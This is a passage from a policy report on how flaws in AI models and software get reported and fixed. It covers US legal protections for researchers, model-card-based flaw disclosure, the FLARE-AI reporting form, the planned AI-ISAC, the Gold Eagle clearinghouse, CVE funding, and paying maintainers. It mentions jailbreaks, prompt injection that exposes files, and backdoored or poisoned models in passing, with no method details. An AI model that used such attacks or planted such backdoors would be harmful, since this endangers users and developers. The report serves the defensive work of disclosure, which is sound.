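In the United States, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors in 2022 to decline hacking charges against people doing good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm. Testing for a prompt injection that exposes files qualifies, but testing for a jailbreak that produces hateful text may not. The policy does not stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting.

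US copyright law has a similar gap. Its rules let security researchers bypass some technical locks on software, but in 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. It reasoned that an exemption would not remove the obstacles researchers described, such as losing their accounts, because these came mainly from companies' terms of service.

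California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report dangers, but not outside researchers. It does let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state.

Finders who test a company's hosted model therefore depend mostly on the company's permission. Many companies promise in their disclosure policies not to sue over research that follows the rules, but if a policy excludes jailbreaks, that promise may not cover people who test for them. Piao and colleagues found that few companies explicitly accept jailbreak reports, so a finder who wants to test a hosted model's behaviour should get written permission first or test downloaded weights instead.

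## Proposals for who should handle these reports

The law does not require anyone to handle most of these reports, so researchers, companies and the US government have proposed better arrangements. These proposals can be compared by who would receive a report, who would pay, whether unpaid and abandoned projects would benefit, whether model behaviour is covered, and whether they are in operation yet.

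### Coordinated flaw disclosure

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes judging each model against its developer's stated intent and scope. Unexpected behaviour that falls outside them would count as a flaw. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), by contrast, judges every product against one general definition of a vulnerability.

The promises would go in an extended version of the model card, a document that many developers already publish with their models. The card's statement of intent explains what the model is for and, where possible, gives measurable targets. For example, the developer of a malware detector might promise large customers that it will wrongly flag no more than one harmless file in 1,000 and miss no more than one malicious file in ten. A single missed file would then be an expected error, but a finder who showed a miss rate of three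 in ten would have found a flaw.

The statement of scope lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. A developer could state that a model has no protections, which would put prompt injection out of scope. A complete product would have its own card. If the model's card lists hate speech as a possible output and the product's card lists a filter to block it, the same output would be a flaw in the product but not in the model. NVIDIA and its critics disagree about where such faults belong, and the cards would at least settle the question for each product.

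A finder would submit the inputs, the outputs and an explanation of which promise they break. The developer would check that the examples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour violates the card. It could reject a report if the finder had picked unrepresentative examples. The finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the developer's confidential data.

Cattell and colleagues also want software to verify reports automatically. It would rerun the finder's examples, add the accepted ones to the developer's tests and repeat them on later versions to catch faults that return. This should suit open weights, because anyone who publishes a retrained copy could run the same tests.

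A weakness is that developers write their own cards, so a developer who promises little has few flaws to answer for. Cattell and colleagues describe the card for one Mistral base model as too sparse for their process. They propose a "common use" clause, under which a use that becomes popular enough comes into scope even if the developer never intended it. The threshold could be a share of users or a number of deployments. However, nobody can count the people running open weights at home, and an attacker can easily inflate download counts, as the fake Privacy Filter showed.

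The proposal does not settle who would pay the panel. Cattell and colleagues suggest that the expert panels already planned for AI audits could do the work, and they expect few appeals because finders and suppliers usually resolve software reports between themselves. They may be underestimating appeals over jailbreaks, which several developers refuse to accept as security reports. An abandoned project would have nobody to write the card or answer the finder.

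They planned a trial for August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, with model cards, a developer who would respond to reports and a panel to settle disputes. A trial like this can show whether the process works, but not whether a reluctant developer would accept a ruling against it. No permanent panel appears to exist.

### FLARE-AI: one report, many recipients

Longpre and colleagues started with a more basic problem, which is that finders do not know where to send a report. They compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

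- **Finding a channel.** Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.
- **Knowing what qualifies.** Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, for instance, but accepts only three in its bounty programme.
- **Giving the right details.** OpenAI's bounty form has seven fields and the MITRE ATLAS form has 53. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients said they need to know this to decide what is urgent.
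- **Sharing reports.** Eight systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, but there is little evidence that developers tell competitors about flaws they may share.
- **Handling illegal evidence.** A finder may break the law merely by keeping or sending an image of child sexual abuse that a model has generated. Only the AI Incident Database's form had guidance on this.

One proposal is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form. Its first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the finder to the appropriate authorities and ends. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has 30.

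FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other software can read. The finder can download the file and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies, coordinators and databases. If the report names Tern-8B, the invented open-weight model, FLARE-AI adds the model's developer and other relevant recipients to the list. It then delivers the report by email or directly into the recipients' systems. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves.

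One submission through FLARE-AI could have replaced most of the separate notices about the two jailbreaks in CERT/CC's 2025 note. But FLARE-AI only delivers reports, so finders would still need a coordinator such as CERT/CC in difficult cases.

Longpre and colleagues say they want their new form to connect the existing reporting systems instead of competing with them. The design supports this, since reports go to organisations that already handle them. Some fragmentation would remain, because two databases that receive the same report may still give it different numbers.

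Volume is a bigger concern, because a system that can send one report to dozens of organisations can also send them a report of an invented flaw. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the system if it lacks access controls, and that small developers may struggle to use machine-readable reports. The 49 experts consulted included 14 academics and nine people from AI developers, but there was no separate group for volunteer maintainers, who have the least time to deal with extra reports.

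FLARE-AI also does not yet track a flaw into retrained versions of a model, which Longpre and colleagues leave for future work. A report about Tern-8B might reach its developer but not the volunteer who compressed the most popular copy. The software can only send reports about an abandoned framework to an address that nobody reads.

The 2026 paper links to an early demo and reports that several organisations have committed to receiving reports. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and their comments led to clearer wording and more "unknown" options. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up fixes. It should be cheap to run because it stores little, but someone will have to keep dozens of contacts up to date.

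### The AI information-sharing centre

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended creating an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share intelligence about AI threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Banks, hospitals and other industries already have such centres, where organisations warn one another about attacks.

The AI information-sharing center does not appear to have opened. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

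Palo Alto Networks supports the centre and wants it to build on systems that security teams already use. Its main proposed addition is a catalogue of harmful AI artefacts, such as backdoored models and poisoned datasets, which it says CVE excludes. That claim is slightly too broad, because tampered copies of legitimate models can qualify for CVE. A catalogue entry for the fake Privacy Filter might still have warned companies whose employees had already downloaded it.

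CVE records would be a clumsy way to list such files because attackers can upload new copies faster than people can write records. A frequently updated blocklist, like the ones antivirus companies maintain, would probably work better. Records with permanent numbers make more sense for backdoored models that many people have already copied and retrained.

Palo Alto Networks does not propose a budget or explain how an outside finder would submit a report. If the centre serves mainly large infrastructure operators, a volunteer maintainer might learn of a threat only from a member who passed on the warning.

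### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is a US government clearinghouse for the growing number of software vulnerabilities that people find with AI. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House announced it on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. Their job is to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, confirm that flaws are real, merge duplicates, and decide which fixes matter most.

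The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had already begun taking in vulnerabilities, but McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* says it was not open to the public. Both can be true if only selected participants were using it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs without ordering companies to make them.

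CISA told other finders to keep using VINCE, the reporting platform that CERT/CC had hosted since 2020. But on 17 September CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). CISA describes the new form as clearer and has automated more of the work of publishing advisories. The agency had also sponsored the old platform, so the change may make little difference to most finders. But those who would rather not give a government agency details of an unpatched flaw now have another reason to try the maintainer first.

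In August, Cybersecurity Dive interviewed security experts who doubted that Gold Eagle could do everything the government wanted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosure, pointed out that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants. Other researchers will keep testing whatever they choose and writing directly to maintainers.

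Reports still seem to need validation, because the invented SQLite flaws received CVE IDs. Only weeks later, Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, thought this need was "probably a bit outdated", because people had become better at separating real flaws from AI inventions.

However, Moussouris said CERT/CC did not have enough analysts to check reports for a programme of this size. Reports could wait weeks or months. The move to VINCE-NT changes who hosts the platform but does not by itself add analysts, and the White House said Gold Eagle would use existing government resources. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, would prefer to rebuild CISA's staff and its relationships with industry.

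Moussouris also questioned the Treasury's role, since researchers and maintainers have worked with CERT/CC and CISA for years but not with the Treasury. A central store of unpatched flaws would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. This risk is more serious for Gold Eagle than for FLARE-AI, which does not store reports centrally.

Some of the experts saw more value in helping people install fixes. Lorenc said the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Gold Eagle could also publicise patches that users write for old versions of open-source software the original developers no longer support. This could help people who depend on a major abandoned agent framework, but a volunteer's email agent probably isn't important enough to get the government's attention.

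Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* adds that a central office cannot set one patching order that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. The office could still tell them which flaws attackers are using and let each decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle's published aims concern software vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak of an open-weight model would still have to be reported elsewhere. The Record reports that the clearinghouse relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share threat information. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so a company should confirm that Congress has renewed it before joining.

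The objection that new bodies deepen fragmentation applies more strongly to Gold Eagle than to FLARE-AI. Three industry projects had started in the month before Gold Eagle, and Moussouris argues that it overlaps with all of them. CISA says the clearinghouse supplements private efforts and does not replace them, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. But a maintainer may still hear about the same flaw from the finder, an industry group and the government. Gold Eagle is supposed to remove duplicate reports, but it could add to them until the organisers agree, as Lorenc hopes they will, on "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

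Moussouris recommends measuring repair rates and patching times before a programme starts, so people can later tell whether it helped. For volunteer projects, counting the messages maintainers receive about each flaw would also be useful.

### Who should pay for CVE

Most of these proposals assume that CVE will continue, but the program depends on one sponsor, CISA. CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, holds the contract with MITRE.

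CISA extended that contract at the last minute in April 2025. If it had lapsed, the shared service for reserving IDs and publishing records might have stopped, though CNAs could still have published advisories on their own sites. Small agent projects would have had particular trouble, because many rely on MITRE as the CNA of last resort.

Members of the CVE Board responded to the scare by announcing the CVE Foundation, a non-profit intended to host the programme without depending on one government. The extension of MITRE's contract ran at least until March 2026, according to Energy Central's *Don't worry about the CVE Program*. The same commentator predicted in *Is the NVD digging out of the deep hole*, also on Energy Central, that the Foundation would probably take over the contract then.

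CISA still funds CVE and sets its direction, and MITRE still runs it. In September 2026, CISA published a white paper on a "Quality Era Framework", which defines four dimensions of quality, according to *Change on Horizon for CVE Program* (gHale, 2026). It is unclear how long the present funding will last, so another scare over funding is possible.

A foundation with several sponsors would be less vulnerable to one government's budget decisions, but it would have conflicts of interest. The most likely donors are large software and security companies, many of which are CNAs. The CVE Board wants to penalise CNAs that break its rules, and a foundation might hesitate to penalise a company that paid a tenth of its budget. Contributions from several governments, with a limit on any one donor's share, would reduce both risks. GCVE's decentralised numbering avoids these conflicts.

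Money for CVE would not necessarily improve the NVD, which a different department runs. On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for an age of AI, with replies due by 13 October (*NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, replied jointly with the Software Safety Institute. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to the whole CVE ecosystem. This wider scope is sensible because NIST spends much of its effort adding details that CNAs could have put in the original records.

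More reliable funding would help abandoned projects if some of it paid for staff at the CNAs of last resort. It would not bring jailbreaks into CVE, because that would require a change to the rules.

| Proposal | Who receives the report | Who pays | Unpaid or abandoned projects | Model behaviour | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated flaw disclosure | The developer, with appeals to a panel | Undecided | Only if someone writes a model card and answers reports | Yes | Proposal, with a pilot planned for 2024 |
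| FLARE-AI | Recipients the finder chooses | Long-term funding unclear | Only if they have a working contact | Yes | Demo, with commitments from some recipients |
| AI-ISAC | Probably member organisations | Undecided | Probably only indirectly | Possibly | No sign of a launch |
| Gold Eagle | US agencies and the participants they work with | US government, from existing resources | Possibly, if the software is important enough | Not in its published aims | Running for participants |
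| CVE Foundation | CNAs, as now | Several sponsors | Yes, through CNAs of last resort | Only what CVE rules allow | Does not run CVE |

### Paying for fixes

None of the proposals in the table pays a maintainer to write a patch. Moussouris argues that finding bugs was "never the bottleneck", and the number of confirmed flaws still waiting for fixes supports this. Otto (2026) writes in *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* that some open-source maintainers are so overloaded that they have stopped accepting AI-generated reports. An OpenAI executive quoted in the article wants researchers to send better findings and coordinate more. That would save maintainers time, but they would still have to fix the code.

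Three coalitions that began in the summer of 2026 offer different kinds of help. According to Luta Security, the Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, sells fixes. Wiley's guide mentions a fourth, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which plans to use AI tools to find flaws in software and AI agents and manage the patches. Its focus on agents makes it the most obvious partner for an agent framework run by volunteers, but finding more flaws would help only if the alliance also supplied people to fix them.

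Akrites makes the clearest promise to abandoned projects. On the oss-security mailing list, one participant feared that it would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" whenever a project was too slow. Another replied with the Linux Foundation's announcement. According to the announcement, Akrites will take that role only when a critical package has no active maintainer, and fixes will otherwise go back to the original project "on maintainers' terms".

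That is a reasonable division of authority, but someone has to decide when a maintainer counts as inactive. Mailhand's maintainer was away for more than three weeks, so a group that stepped in after two weeks would have taken over a project that was still maintained. Akrites would do better to wait until a project has gone months without releases or replies, and to return control if the maintainer comes back.

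The promise is also limited to critical packages and fixes for their latest versions. It might help with an abandoned PDF library that a popular agent framework includes, but probably not with a little-used framework. If others have copied the library under new names, users of those copies may need separate patches.

Lightwell's model has a more reliable source of income because companies pay for the fixes. A company that relies on a three-year-old version of a program may be glad to buy a fix for it. But paying customers may get protection while everyone else waits, and attackers may study the customers' patch in the meantime. Chainguard's early PHP release showed how this can happen. Sellers could reduce the risk by giving each fix to the original project and agreeing on a common release time. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to share component fixes should make such sharing more common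 in Europe from December 2027.

Direct payments to maintainers would reach projects before they were abandoned. Moussouris wants governments to fund the people who fix open-source software, and would require companies that sell closed software to spend a share of their profits on the libraries they use. She also suggests liability laws for commercial suppliers and stronger terms in purchasing contracts. A levy on profits would be hard to distribute fairly, since a company may use thousands of libraries and the most heavily used ones don't always need work. Purchasing contracts could take effect sooner than a levy. A company that builds a product on Mailhand could pay Mailhand's maintainer for a set number of days of security work each year.

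Even well-funded projects can leave flaws unfixed, as PHP did when its security team could not agree on a fix. Funders should therefore ask who can make the final decision on a fix and who takes over when that person is away.

No amount of funding can get a patch to every copy of an open-weight model, so funders could instead pay people to test popular derivatives for a reported flaw and to build filters for companies that still run the old versions. None of the four coalitions appears to offer this.
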